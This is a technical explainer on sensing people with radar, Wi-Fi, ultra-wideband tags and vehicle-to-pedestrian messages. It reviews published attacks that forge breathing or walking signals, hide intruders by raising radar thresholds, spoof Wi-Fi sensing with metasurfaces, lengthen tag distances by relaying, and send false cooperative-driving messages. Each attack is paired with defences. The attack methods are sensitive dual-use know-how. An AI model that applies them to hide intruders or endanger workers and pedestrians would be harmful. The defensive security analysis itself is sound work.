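Many radars that detect people transmit a continuous signal whose frequency rises steadily for a few milliseconds or less, then starts again from the bottom. Engineers call each rise a chirp. An echo from an object at distance $d$ arrives after a time $2d/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. By then the transmitted frequency has risen further, and the difference between the two, the beat frequency $f_b$, gives the distance:

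$$f_b = k\,\frac{2d}{c}, \qquad d = \frac{c f_b}{2k}.$$

Here $k$ is the slope of the chirp, the rate at which its frequency rises. *Emulation and Malicious Attacks to Doppler and FMCW Radars for Human Sensing* (Nallabolu, Rodriguez and Li, 2023) used a laboratory radar whose frequency rose by 400 MHz in 4 milliseconds. The echo from a person 3 metres away arrives after 20 nanoseconds, during which the frequency rises by 2,000 Hz. The radar sorts echoes into distance steps of about 37 centimetres, so a breathing chest stays in the same step.

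To detect breathing, the radar uses the phase of the echo, which is the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when it returns. If the chest moves by $\Delta d$, the path there and back changes by twice as much, and the phase changes by

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{4\pi\,\Delta d}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Suppose the chest moves 2 millimetres. At 5.8 GHz the wavelength is about 52 millimetres and the phase changes by 0.5 radian, or 28 degrees. At 77 GHz, a frequency that many car radars use, the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres and the phase changes by 6.5 radians, slightly more than a full turn. Two readings taken at either end of the breath would then look almost the same. The software has to follow the phase in small steps, which works as long as the distance changes by less than about a millimetre from one reading to the next.

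The higher frequency is more sensitive, but the lower one passes through walls better. Nallabolu and colleagues cite measurements in which signals between 4 and 8 GHz lost less than 10 decibels in concrete blocks, so more than a tenth of the power got through. A radar signal has to cross the wall twice, out and back, so the wall losses alone would leave more than a hundredth of its power.

A walking person also shifts the frequency of the echo, by $2vf/c$ for a speed $v$ towards the radar and a transmitted frequency $f$. At 1.5 m/s and 5.8 GHz, the shift is 58 Hz. The arms and legs swing at their own speeds and add weaker shifts around the main one. Software can use this pattern to distinguish a walking person from a rolling cart.

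### Why a presence sensor keeps what breathes

The wall behind a seated person often returns a much stronger echo than the person does. But the wall's echo hardly changes from one chirp to the next, so the software can remove it by subtracting a running average or filtering out slow changes, which leaves the echoes from whatever moved. Normal rates are 12 to 30 breaths and 60 to 100 heartbeats a minute, according to Nallabolu and colleagues, so a presence sensor looks for movements that repeat between about 0.2 and 2 times a second.

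A filter's lower frequency limit can cause the radar to miss a person. A filter that cuts off at 0.2 Hz, or 12 cycles a minute, weakens the signal from a sleeper who breathes ten times a minute. Lowering the limit preserves that signal but also lets through more of the radar's own slow drift.

Phantom detections arise because other things move at the same rates as breathing and heartbeats. A resting dog takes perhaps 15 to 30 breaths a minute, within the human range. A large ceiling fan with four blades that turns 20 times a minute moves a blade past any given point 80 times a minute, which is a plausible heart rate. Faster vibrations can also appear at these rates. If the radar takes 10 readings a second and a machine vibrates 30.3 times a second, each reading falls slightly later in the vibration's cycle, and the readings trace out a slow wave of 0.3 Hz, the rate of someone who breathes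 18 times a minute. Taking readings more often prevents this effect, called aliasing, as does a filter that removes the fast vibration before the software reduces the number of readings.

Vibration of the vehicle that carries the radar is harder to deal with, because the radar measures only relative movement. If an idling engine shakes a 77 GHz radar by a tenth of a millimetre, the phase of every echo changes by about 0.3 radian, and the echo from a nearby wall can resemble a heartbeat. The software can subtract the movement that all the echoes share, but only if it can identify some that come from stationary objects. A robot driving at 0.5 m/s covers 2 millimetres, the distance a chest moves during a breath, in 4 milliseconds, so it usually has to stop before it can search for breathing.

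Detecting breathing also takes time. At 12 breaths a minute, one breath lasts five seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, three times its stopping distance. Breathing can therefore help a rescue robot or a parked car tell a person from a heated mannequin, but detecting it is too slow for a car approaching either.

### Imitating a walk, a breath and a heartbeat

The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who jam a radio sensor with noise from those who forge a signal. Noise can hide a person, but the sensor's output stops making sense, so the machine can at least detect that something is wrong. A forged signal is harder to notice. Most early forgeries against radar imitated cars or stationary objects, and a presence sensor discards anything stationary.

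Nallabolu and colleagues therefore set out to imitate the two kinds of motion such a sensor keeps, walking and chest movement. Their 5.8 GHz laboratory prototype receives the radar's signal, changes its frequency or phase, and sends it back. Because the prototype reuses the radar's own chirp, it does not have to be synchronized with the start of each chirp.

For the walk, they recorded the signal of a real person walking away from a simple radar that measures speed but not distance. A device 2.5 metres from the radar then applied the recorded pattern to the radar's signal. The resulting chart of speed over time closely resembled the original, including the movements of the limbs. Swapping the two halves of the recorded signal could make the phantom walk the other way.

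To imitate a breathing chest, they varied the phase by 50 degrees at 15 breaths a minute, which the phase formula converts to about 3.5 millimetres of chest movement. They added a much smaller movement at 72 beats a minute for the heartbeat. With the device 1.5 metres from the radar, a phantom appeared at 2.4 metres, and the analysis recovered both rates. The extra 0.9 metres came from the time the signal spent inside the device. The phantom also appeared when a wall 25 centimetres thick stood between the radar and the device.

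A more elaborate version also shifted the frequency, which changes the apparent distance. With the device again 1.5 metres away, the phantom appeared at 4.9 metres in one test and at 1.65 metres in another. The paper counts the 1.65-metre result as a phantom closer than the device, because the device's internal delay alone would have put it at about 2.65 metres. That phantom was still 0.15 metres behind the device. In theory a larger shift would bring it in front, but the tests did not show this.

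The prototype deceived two methods of detecting people. The first filters out slow changes, and the phantom passed easily because it was designed to move at the right rate. The second checks that the strength of the echo fluctuates as the chest moves, which happens because a body is not a flat plate. The phantom's echo was too steady at first, so Nallabolu and colleagues made its strength fluctuate too. This was enough to pass, although they acknowledge that it does not truly reproduce a body. The fluctuation left a small peak at 20 Hz in the phase data, and no chest moves at that frequency, so a stricter check could have exposed the phantom.

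The paper calls both methods state of the art, which seems generous, since neither uses a trained classifier. The experiments demonstrate the methods on a radar the group built, and the paper gives no success rate over many trials. The calculated maximum distance is 15 metres for the version that shifts frequency and at least 30 metres for the simpler one, but the published tests stayed within a few metres.

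A device can also imitate a heartbeat without retransmitting anything. To protect privacy, Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaHeart*, used a programmable metasurface, a panel of many small reflectors whose response to radio waves a controller can change electronically. In their scenario, an intruder uses radar to monitor a user's heartbeat, and the panel produces a false heartbeat signal. It worked whether or not the user was in the room, with an overall accuracy above 98%, though the panel has to stand in a suitable part of the monitored area. Zivanovic told Biometric Update that the scenario was staged to show a technically possible use.

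The trials with Alice away matter for person detection because the radar received a heartbeat signal from a place where nobody was present. But a heart-rate monitor is designed on the assumption that somebody is there. A presence sensor might also check for breathing, body size or an earlier arrival, so the 98% figure doesn't carry over to it.

Real movement can deceive a radar too. DeFusco's *Researchers Demonstrate How Wearable Devices Could Fake Vital Signs* describes a 2026 study in which researchers recorded the vibration of one person's chest and replayed it with a small actuator under another person's clothes. The wearer's own breathing interferes, so the device measures it and continually adjusts the actuator to compensate. In experiments with eight participants over six months, the method succeeded more than 80% of the time.

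Success there meant that the system mistook the wearer for someone else. A person was present in every trial, so the radar was still right to detect one. The same idea would probably be easier to apply to a mannequin, which has no breathing to cancel. Test engineers use breathing simulators for that purpose. Under the earlier definitions, this would be a staged condition rather than spoofing, because the radar correctly measures a real movement.

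### Hiding a person by raising the threshold

A radar counts an echo as an object only if it is stronger than a set threshold. A fixed threshold would produce many false detections in a cluttered place or miss weak echoes in a quiet one, so most radars adapt the threshold to the surroundings. They sort the echoes into a grid of cells by distance and speed, and compare each cell with its neighbours.

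Suppose the threshold is five times the average level of the neighbouring cells, and a person returns an echo of 10. If the neighbours average 1, the threshold is 5 and the radar detects the person. If they average 3, the threshold is 15 and the radar misses the person, even though the echo is unchanged.

The usual version of this method chooses the multiple from the rate of false alarms that the engineer will accept:

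$$T = N\left(P^{-1/N} - 1\right)\bar{I}.$$

$T$ is the threshold, $\bar{I}$ the average level of the $N$ neighbouring cells and $P$ the accepted probability that an empty cell passes. With 56 neighbours and a probability of one in 100,000, the threshold is about 12.8 times the average. At that probability, a grid of 10,000 cells would still produce a phantom in about one scan out of ten. Lowering the multiple to detect weak echoes would produce more phantoms, so it is not much of a solution.

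*Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection* (Akinwale, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, mmVeil, that used this rule to hide an intruder from a security radar. The attack surrounds the intruder with rotating metal reflectors that cost less than 100 dollars. The reflectors return strong echoes at slightly different distances and speeds, which fall into the neighbouring cells and raise the threshold for the intruder. Each reflector also raises the threshold for the others, so at the right moments the radar detects none of them.

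They counted the share of frames in which the radar registered no moving object at all:

| Intruder and setting | Frames with nothing registered |
|---|---|
| Robot in an empty car park | 44% |
| Person in the car park | 15% |
| Person with radio-absorbing foam on the chest | 39% |
| Robot in a corridor 1.5 metres wide | 34% |

Without the reflectors, the radar detected the robot in every frame. People were harder to hide because a human body returns a stronger echo than the robot did, and different parts of the body move at different speeds. In the corridor, reflections off the walls probably disturbed the pattern of distances and speeds that the attack depends on.

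The radar took 40 frames a second and, even in the attack's best case in the table, registered something in about 22 of them. A tracker could probably follow the intruder through the gaps, unless the empty frames came in long runs. For a robot that only needs to avoid a collision, registering a reflector is as good as registering the person carrying it. In these tests, the intruders moved at 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace, and stayed at least 10 metres from the radar.

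The result also depended heavily on how finely the radar divides distance and speed. Across 15 combinations of these settings, the share of empty frames ranged from 0 to 46%. Akinwale and colleagues found no rule that predicts which settings are safe, and recommend testing a configuration before installing it.

Replacing the average with the median almost eliminated the effect. If seven of nine neighbouring cells have a level of 1 and two have a level of 10 because of reflectors, the average is 3 but the median is 1. A threshold of five times that level therefore drops from 15 to 5, and the person's echo of 10 passes again. An attacker would have to fill more than half of the cells to move the median much, though Akinwale and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated arrangement might do so. They also point out that the intruder remains easy to pick out in the full grid, so a trained detector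 could replace the threshold, but it would need more data and computing.

This weakness can occur without an attacker. When a worker walks beside a forklift or a metal trolley, the radar receives strong reflections from an object at nearly the same distance and speed as the worker. Tests of warehouse radar should include that scene and compare the average and the median on it.

### Wi-Fi as a movement sensor

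Wi-Fi devices can detect movement without radar. To read the data in each packet, a receiver estimates how the room has altered the signal on its way from the transmitter. The signal arrives directly and by reflecting off walls, furniture and people. When a person moves or breathes, the paths that reflect off them change length, which changes the combined signal. The 2025 Wi-Fi sensing standard makes this kind of sensing a regular function of Wi-Fi. According to Kortz and colleagues, the body that sets mobile phone standards has studied similar sensing for collision avoidance in drones and factory robots.

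To deceive such a sensor, Kortz and colleagues place a metasurface, a panel with 256 elements, in the room. They record a real event, such as a person waving, and search for a sequence of panel settings that changes the radio signal in the same way. A neural network predicts the effect of each setting because there are too many combinations to try. In a new room, the network needed about 30,000 measurements to become as accurate as the measuring equipment allowed. It needed far fewer after a small change to a familiar room.

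Earlier attacks switched such a panel between two settings to imitate a speed pattern. This could deceive software that analysed only speed, but it left abrupt jumps in the raw signal that natural movement doesn't produce. Kortz and colleagues copy the raw signal itself, aiming for the measurement level of deception, where checks on that signal no longer help. In their laboratory, the copy of a single channel at a single frequency differed from the original by about 0.02% of the signal's energy, compared with 0.008% between repeated measurements of an unchanged room. The difference grew to about 0.2% for 16 antenna pairs over a wide band, because one panel setting then had to match many values at once. This was too large to pass for a repeated measurement.

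The attacker cannot read the sensor's data, so he has to learn in some other way how the panel affects it. Kortz and colleagues consider five settings:

| How the attacker learns the panel's effect | What the experiments showed | What would deny him this |
|---|---|---|
| He controls the device whose signals the sensor measures | Close copies of walking, clapping and sitting down | Sensing only with trusted devices |
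| He overhears the unencrypted feedback that Wi-Fi devices exchange | False breathing accepted by three published estimators | Encrypting the feedback or randomising the signals it describes |
| He rebuilds the set-up in another room | 34% of imitated activities classified as intended | Secret sensor settings and randomly changing beams |
| He places his own antenna in the room | 58% of imitated activities classified as intended | Secret sensor settings and randomly changing beams |
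| He visits once and records how an object reflects radio waves | Copies of three objects with metal surfaces | None of the measures above |

The unencrypted feedback is the most avoidable of these weaknesses. Wi-Fi receivers report their channel estimates to the transmitter so that it can aim its beams. Under the standard, these reports are sent as plain text, so an attacker can read the same data as the sensing software. In the test, a person breathed 10 times a minute, and the three estimators calculated rates of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 from the imitation. This shows that the attack does not depend on the estimator's design. However, the test covered only one breathing rate, and the estimators calculate a rate rather than decide whether anyone is there.

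The activity classifier chose between clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It correctly identified 92% of genuine recordings, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The attacker got the classifier to give his intended answer 58% of the time with his own antenna in the room, and 34% of the time with a replica of the set-up. The replica result is weak evidence of success because it varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 13 percentage points). The classifier correctly identified only 47% of even the genuine movements recorded in the replica, so much of the loss came from the replica itself.

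The classifier had no option for an empty room, so it assigned every signal to one of five human activities, even imitations whose samples had been shuffled. The 58% therefore measures how well the attacker could choose the activity, not how often a presence sensor would register a phantom person. That rate could be higher or lower.

These experiments all took place indoors in static scenes, and none involved a robot or a vehicle. The attack assumes that nothing else moves between the measurements and the replay, because people or furniture in new positions change the signal paths the network has learned. If a moving robot carries the receiver, all of those paths change continuously. The attacker would have to relearn the panel's effect as the robot drives, which none of these experiments demonstrated. The attacker also needs a recording of the event and access to the room to install the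 panel.

Metasurfaces can also hide people. *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes RIStealth, which defeats indoor intruder detection by reflecting signals away from the sensors. The survey notes that a passive panel generates no signal of its own, so a guard searching for an unauthorised transmitter will not find one. The effect may look like ordinary signal fading or a faulty device. Publicly documented incidents are still rare, and most of the evidence comes from prototypes.

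### Countermeasures and the attacks that survive them

Varying a radar's chirps often fails against false echoes, because many of the devices that create them return the radar's own signal. If the radar starts each chirp at a random phase, the returned chirp has the same phase, and if the radar pauses, the false echo pauses too. The equivalent defence for LiDAR, random pulse timing, works quite well, but a mirror defeats coded LiDAR pulses because it also returns the sensor's own signal.

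*mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this outdoors with a 24 GHz radar on a vehicle, at distances of up to 100 metres. The attack created phantom vehicles rather than people, but it is better evidence for road use than the laboratory work at 5.8 GHz, because the radar was a commercial product and both the radar and the attacker could move.

Changing the slope of the chirp is more promising. A device that fakes distance adds a fixed frequency shift, which the radar divides by the slope to calculate distance. With the slope that Nallabolu and colleagues used, a shift of 1.5 kHz adds 2.25 metres. If the next chirp is twice as steep, the same shift adds only 1.1 metres, so the phantom moves by more than a metre while the measured distance to a real body stays the same. Nallabolu and colleagues conclude that this would stop the distance-shifting version of their device but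 not the simpler one, which adds no frequency shift. They did not test either prediction. Vennam and colleagues' device also estimates the slope from the signals it receives and adjusts to changes, so the radar would have to vary the slope unpredictably and faster than the device can follow.

Hopping to another frequency with the same slope doesn't help if the device can handle that frequency, but neither the device nor a metasurface works outside its band. Kortz and colleagues' panel works around 5 GHz, so it couldn't fool a sensor that also measured at 60 GHz. A sensor using two bands could also check that their phase changes agree, because the phase change for a given movement is proportional to the frequency. A chest that moves 2 millimetres changes the phase by about 0.5 radian at 5.8 GHz and 5 radians at 60 GHz, so an attacker would need two closely matched devices to pass the check.

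Comparing readings from radars in two places exposes phantoms that depend on added distance. Suppose a warehouse robot and a radar on the wall are each 10 metres from a device, in directions at right angles, and the device adds 3 metres to the distance each radar measures. Each radar places the phantom 3 metres behind the device along its own line of sight, so the two positions are about 4.2 metres apart. If the device responds to only one radar, the other detects nothing at the phantom's position. For two radars 1.5 metres apart on a car, with the same distances, the positions would differ by only about 45 centimetres, which is easy to mistake for measurement error.

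Small changes of viewpoint may also fail to reveal that a panel is imitating an object. When Kortz and colleagues moved their panel over a range of 44 centimetres, its reflection remained more like that of the imitated object than that of any other object. Adding antennas still makes the attack harder, because the panel has to produce the right reflection at all of them at once.

A radar can check whether several properties of an echo change consistently over time. As a person approaches, their distance should shrink at the speed indicated by the Doppler shift, and their echo should get stronger. Crude phantoms fail these checks, but Vennam and colleagues designed their device to control distance, speed and signal strength separately. A radar can also check the rhythm of breathing, which varies from breath to breath in people but was perfectly regular in Nallabolu and colleagues' phantom.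 A replayed recording has natural variation, so it passes this check until it starts to repeat.

The software can also check whether it tracked the person's arrival. Somebody sitting in the middle of a warehouse must have walked in, so a tracker that covers the entrances should have followed them. If a breathing figure appears without such a track, the software should check it with another sensor. This method doesn't work in rubble, where every survivor was there before the robot arrived.

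An actuator can pass most of these checks because its movement is real. The phase change is correct in every band, the position is the same from every viewpoint, and varying the chirps makes no difference. DeFusco reports that the researchers propose comparing chest movement with subtle vibrations of the face. This would catch a device that imitates only chest movement, but the radar needs fine resolution to separate the two signals, and the person must face the sensor. Both conditions may fail for a survivor under debris, so a rescue robot that required both signals would miss people it could otherwise find.

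## Checking phones, tags and radio messages

A phone transmits just as well when nobody is carrying it, so an attacker needs only a phone to imitate a person carrying one. Imitating breathing is harder because it requires a machine that moves like a chest. A receiver can also miss people who carry no device or one with a flat battery.

A receiver cannot detect a person who carries no working device. If 80% of the people on a site carry a working tag, a machine that relies on tags alone misses at least 20% of people. If its receiver also fails to pick up a working tag on one approach in twenty, it detects 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of people and misses 24%. Checking again helps less than it does with a camera, because a visitor without a tag will still have none on the next approach.

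### Overheard phone signals

Phones transmit even when nobody is using them. They search for Wi-Fi networks, send short Bluetooth signals to accessories and check in with the mobile network. A rescue drone or a security robot can listen for these transmissions.

The simplest way to estimate how far away a phone is uses the strength of its signal. If the power is $P_0$ decibels at a known distance $d_0$ and the receiver measures $P$, then

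$$d = d_0 \times 10^{(P_0 - P)/(10n)},$$

where $n$ describes how quickly the signal fades and is about 2 in open air. A concrete slab that weakens the signal by 10 decibels makes the phone seem about three times as far away as it is. A stronger transmitter makes it seem nearer. The receiver rarely knows enough about the slab or the transmitter to correct for either, so a search team does better to follow the signal to where it is strongest than to rely on a calculated distance.

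The number of devices is a poor guide to the number of people. Someone with a phone, a watch and wireless earphones carries several transmitters. Many phones also periodically change the address they broadcast to prevent tracking, so one phone can look like several. An attacker can inflate the count further by broadcasting many addresses from a single transmitter.

A phone signal gives a rescue crew good reason to search a spot, even if the phone turns out to be lost or planted by a tester. The signal is weaker evidence for a security robot, because an intruder can leave his phone at home, and the phone of a driver waiting outside the fence can set off the alarm.

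### Tags that keep machines away from workers

A worn tag lets a machine measure distance by timing a radio signal, which is much more precise than estimating it from the signal's strength. Forklifts and robots can then slow down whenever a tag comes within a set radius. Ultra-wideband radio suits measuring distance this way because its pulses last only a few nanoseconds. Van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues (2023), in *SECREDAS*, used it to locate pedestrians at a test junction in Helmond, the Netherlands, because less precise positions would have caused false warnings.

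The machine sends a pulse and the tag replies after a delay $T_{reply}$. If the reply arrives $T_{round}$ after the machine sent its pulse, the distance is

$$d = \frac{c\,(T_{round} - T_{reply})}{2}.$$

As with LiDAR, an error of one nanosecond in the round-trip time changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. If the tag waits one millisecond before replying and its clock is wrong by ten parts per million, the machine's estimate of the delay is off by 10 nanoseconds and its estimate of the distance by 1.5 metres. A further exchange in the opposite direction cancels most of this error.

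The wearer's body can cause a more dangerous mistake by making him seem farther away than he is. Suppose a worker stands 4 metres from a forklift with his back to it and the tag on his chest. His body blocks the direct pulse, so the receiver instead times one that bounced off a rack. The measured distance is then 7 metres, and a forklift set to slow down at 5 metres keeps its speed.

An attacker could also falsify the measured distance. Authenticated ranging makes this harder. The machine and the tag use a shared secret key to generate a sequence of pulses that nobody else can predict. An attacker cannot send the reply early without knowing the sequence, and cannot relay the genuine reply faster than light. The tag is therefore no farther away than the measured distance.

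One weakness is that the receiver has to look for faint early pulses, because the direct signal is often weaker than its reflections. If it accepts faint pulses too readily, it may mistake noise or an attacker's random pulses for an early arrival. A stricter receiver avoids this mistake but is more likely to miss a direct pulse that has passed through a body.

A keyless car lock needs an upper limit on the key's distance, because a thief wants the key to seem near. A worker is in danger when their tag seems farther away than it is, and authentication alone does not prevent that. An attacker who blocks the tag's genuine reply and repeats it 20 nanoseconds later adds 3 metres to the measured distance. The repeated sequence is still correct, so it passes the cryptographic check.

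Three fixed units placed around the worker, each measuring its distance to the tag, can expose an attacker who can only lengthen those distances. Moving the tag's apparent position to another point inside the triangle formed by the units would bring it closer to at least one of them, so the attacker would have to shorten a distance. Lengthened distances will instead be inconsistent with one another or give a position outside the triangle, and the software can raise an alarm. This works in a warehouse with units on the walls. Antennas a metre apart on a forklift cannot surround a worker, so the forklift would also need the building's measurements.

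Even secure measurements must be protected on their way to the software that uses them. If a central server calculates positions, an attacker can falsify them by altering the data sent to it, without attacking the radio.

### Messages from pedestrians

On public roads, a pedestrian's device can work out its own position, usually from satellite signals, and send it to nearby vehicles. The standard format for these messages is the VRU Awareness Message in Europe (VRU stands for "vulnerable road user") and the Personal Safety Message in the United States.

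A message can alert a car to a person before any sensor on the car has a view of them. Amador Molina, Ronelöv and colleagues tested this at AstaZero, a vehicle proving ground in Sweden (*Protection of Vulnerable Road Users using Hybrid Vehicular Networks*, 2022). A pedestrian carrying an ordinary phone walked behind a truck, and the phone sent its position over the mobile network to a server. A roadside unit then broadcast a Personal Safety Message, and an icon appeared on the driver's screen before the pedestrian came into view. The test was a proof of concept, and the paper gives no success rate.

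Any such message is out of date by the time the car receives it. If it is half a second old, a person walking at 1.4 m/s has moved 0.7 metres and a car at 50 km/h has moved about 7 metres. The car can correct exactly for its own movement, and for the pedestrian's movement as long as the pedestrian keeps the same speed and direction.

The network is usually a small part of the delay. *Study on Dynamic V2X Use Cases* (2026), by 5GAA, an association of car makers, mobile operators and equipment suppliers, reports average delays in Berlin of 36 to 39 milliseconds from the device to a nearby server and 6 to 8 milliseconds back. The rules for when a device sends can matter much more. *ETSI-Compliant Protection of Connected Vulnerable Road Users* (Genovese, Rapelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the European rules. A device checks every 100 milliseconds whether to send a new message. It sends one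 if, since the last message, the person has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 m/s or turned by more than 4 degrees, or if five seconds have passed. It also sends one if the person is too close to a vehicle or another person.

Someone who walks steadily in a straight line therefore triggers a message only every 2.9 seconds, unless another condition applies. A car at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in that time. The rules are sensible because a steady walk is easy to predict and a turn triggers an update. But if the message sent after a turn is lost, the car predicts the wrong path. To save radio capacity, people who move together may each skip between two and ten messages, so a car that counts recent senders will underestimate the group's size.

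Position errors are a bigger problem than delay. 5GAA recorded how accurate two phones estimated their own positions to be as people walked through cities:

| Phone and place | In the hand | In a back pocket |
|---|---|---|
| OnePlus 11, central London | 3.8 m | 3.8 to 15 m |
| OnePlus 11, dense streets in Atsugi, Japan | 3.8 m | 3.8 to 10 m |
| Pixel 9, central Sacramento | 4 to 28 m | 2.5 to 20 m |

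The phones estimated these errors themselves, and nobody checked them against the true positions. 5GAA suspects that the 2.5-metre estimate in Sacramento came from a position the phone had stored before its owner left a building. A position with a small estimated error may therefore still be wrong.

Amador Molina and colleagues saw a large position error that no attacker had caused. One of them walked to the middle of a bridge in Gothenburg, but the car's screen showed a pedestrian on the far side. They think the phone had lost the satellite signal and switched to a position from the mobile network. A driver relying on the screen would have looked for the pedestrian in the wrong place.

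5GAA calculated how far away a human driver must be warned to brake gently from 50 km/h while a pedestrian crosses a 4-metre lane. The distance is 66.6 metres if the position is accurate and the driver reacts slowly. A position error of 2 metres raises it to 81.9 metres, because the pedestrian may be nearer to the car and may need another second to reach the lane. An error of only 2 metres is optimistic given 5GAA's own recordings. With an error of 10 metres, the same calculation gives about 144 metres, which is more than ten seconds away at that speed. 5GAA already worries that drivers will find a warning at 82 metres superfluous. The calculation also assumes the system can tell whether somebody is in the lane or on the pavement, which is impossible with an error of 10 metres.

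The effect is similar when the device sends directly to the car. In another of 5GAA's examples, a cyclist runs a red light at 25 km/h, hidden from a car that approaches at 60 km/h. The car has 0.66 seconds to receive a message, and a position error of 2 metres can shorten this to 0.37 seconds, enough for three messages. In simulated heavy traffic, each message had about a 95% chance of getting through, so 5GAA puts the chance of losing all three at one in 10,000. That estimate treats the losses as independent, but a lorry that blocks one message will probably block the next two, so the real risk is likely to be higher.

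Phones also have practical drawbacks. The AstaZero app could get current positions only while it was open on an unlocked screen, and users can revoke its access to their location. Amador Molina and colleagues therefore planned to replace the phone with a small computer, probably mounted on the safety vests that visitors receive at check-in. This gives the site control over the device. But a visitor who forgets the vest then has neither the tag nor the high-visibility fabric, which is a common-cause failure for a machine that relies on both.

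### What a signature proves

Vehicles and roadside units sign their messages so that outsiders cannot inject false ones. The sender calculates a signature from the message and a private key, and the receiver checks it with the matching public key. A certificate from a recognised authority shows that the public key belongs to an authorised device. If the check succeeds, someone with access to the private key signed the message and nobody has changed it since.

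A message with a valid signature can still give a false position, as van der Ploeg and colleagues explain. A car's signing keys sit in a tamper-resistant chip, but the speed and position reach that chip over the car's internal network. An attacker who controls the network can overwrite the values before the chip signs them. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021), in *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, call such data "authenticated-but-wrong". Malicious software could do the same on a phone, and a transmitter that imitates satellite signals could give a false position to a phone that is working properly.

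A relay further weakens the link between the signature and the pedestrian. In the AstaZero system, the phone sent its position to a roadside unit, which used it to compose the message. A signature from the roadside unit would identify only that unit, which never measured the pedestrian's position.

In *A Non-Invasive Cyberrisk in Cooperative Driving*, Bapp, Becker and colleagues describe how a hacked phone could cause a crash without anybody breaking into a car, traffic light or other dedicated traffic system. They assume a future in which automated cars agree on manoeuvres by radio. The phone is in a car driven by a human and sends messages that falsely identify the car as automated. An automated car coming the other way detects an obstacle in its lane. On its own, it would brake and perhaps hit the obstacle at low speed. Instead, it asks the oncoming car to move aside, the phone sends a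 message agreeing, and the automated car swerves into the other car's lane.

The human driver does not know about the arrangement. In the simulation, a collision was inevitable if he took longer than about 0.7 seconds to react. Bapp and colleagues cite research that found reaction times of 0.96 to 1.28 seconds for unexpected intrusions, so most drivers would crash.

The attack requires a valid certificate, which the attacker would have to steal or extract from a device, and which authorities can revoke once they notice the misuse. It also requires a phone that can transmit on the vehicles' frequencies, and Genovese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no smartphone supported them. The crashes were only simulated and involved cars rather than pedestrians. The paper is still relevant to pedestrians because the attack exploits the assumption that a message comes from the road user it describes,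 and pedestrian messages rely on the same assumption.

Bapp and colleagues propose that cars confirm an agreement by flickering a code with their headlights, too fast for people to notice. A camera on the other car reads the code and locates the lamp that sent it, which ties the message to a particular vehicle. Each correct bit halves the chance that the sender is guessing, so at 20 bits a second the chance falls to about one in a million after one second. The team tested the signal with a parked sender and a receiver approaching at 20 km/h. A worker's vest could carry a similar light, but a camera could not see it behind a rack, where a radio tag helps most.

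### Checking whether a message is plausible

Signed messages can be false, so a receiver also needs to check their contents, which engineers call misbehaviour detection. Ansari, Petit and colleagues describe it in *VASP* as the second line of defence after authentication. They built 68 attacks for a traffic simulator, all on the messages that cars send about themselves. In one attack, which they rate as high risk, a phantom car suddenly appears right in front of a real one, which could react abruptly if it is automated. An attacker with several certificates can sign the phantom's messages with one and his own with another, which makes the phantom harder to trace.

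A basic check looks at successive positions. If a device reports positions $p_1$ and $p_2$ a time $\Delta t$ apart, with possible errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, the software can require that

$$|p_2 - p_1| \le v_{max}\,\Delta t + e_1 + e_2.$$

If a runner's top speed is 6 m/s, messages arrive one second apart and each reported position can be off by 10 metres, the limit is 26 metres. This would catch a jump across a wide river but not one from the pavement into the road. With an ultra-wideband tag accurate to 0.3 metres, the limit drops to 6.6 metres, which is still wider than a lane.

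The software's response to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Amador Molina and colleagues smoothed the phone's positions by averaging the last few, and considered discarding large jumps in a later version. An average of five positions taken one second apart lags two seconds behind, or 2.8 metres for a walker. If the software discards a position, it should keep the pedestrian at the last plausible one and widen the area where he might be, because deleting him would make the system miss a person over a position error.

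Comparing messages with the car's own sensor data is a more powerful check. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe software that raises an alarm if a message reports a vehicle that the car's sensors don't detect, or omits one that they do. But messages are most useful when the sensors have no view of the person. If a message reports a pedestrian behind a parked truck, the sensor data can't contradict it, as it could if the pedestrian were reported on an empty pavement in clear view. The software therefore has to take into account which areas the sensors can cover, as well as what they detect.

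Vehicles and roadside units can fill some of these gaps through collective perception, in which they share what their sensors detect. This also covers people who carry no device. At the junction in Helmond, a car reported that it was stopping for a red light but drove on. The system detected the contradiction using a roadside camera, warned a pedestrian through her device and turned the traffic lights red. This was a functional demonstration, and van der Ploeg and colleagues left measuring its performance to future work.

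Sharing detections can also spread errors. If a roadside camera misclassifies a mannequin as a pedestrian, it sends that error to every car nearby in a validly signed message. Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues found 16 possible attacks on the European version of the service and rated two as high risk. In another case they describe, somebody blinds a car's sensors so that it fails to report objects it should have detected, and other vehicles may then classify the blinded car as the attacker.

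Most of the suggested defences need several independent reports of the same object, but the rules for saving radio capacity suppress repeated reports. The rule that lets pedestrians in a group skip messages also removes reports that these defences need. Misbehaviour detection will therefore probably perform better in a test where every device sends at its full rate than on a crowded street.

### Adding caution but never removing it

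Very few pedestrians send these messages today, and this is unlikely to change soon. According to 5GAA's July 2026 study, the programmes that rate new cars for safety do not include pedestrian warning services in their plans. They have begun to cover messages between cars, and China's programme has tested a warning based on them since 2024. 5GAA also acknowledges that car makers find it hard to justify the cost of a pedestrian service on its own, and it plans to publish a further report on the business case in late 2026. Its caution about the market is credible because the association exists to promote this technology.

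A car that receives no pedestrian message has therefore learned almost nothing about whether a pedestrian is there. The safe rule is that a device may make a machine more cautious but its absence must never make it less so. In terms of speed,

$$v = \min(v_{sensors},\, v_{messages}),$$

where $v_{sensors}$ is the speed that the machine's own sensors justify and $v_{messages}$ is any lower limit that a message imposes. Without a message, the first term decides alone.

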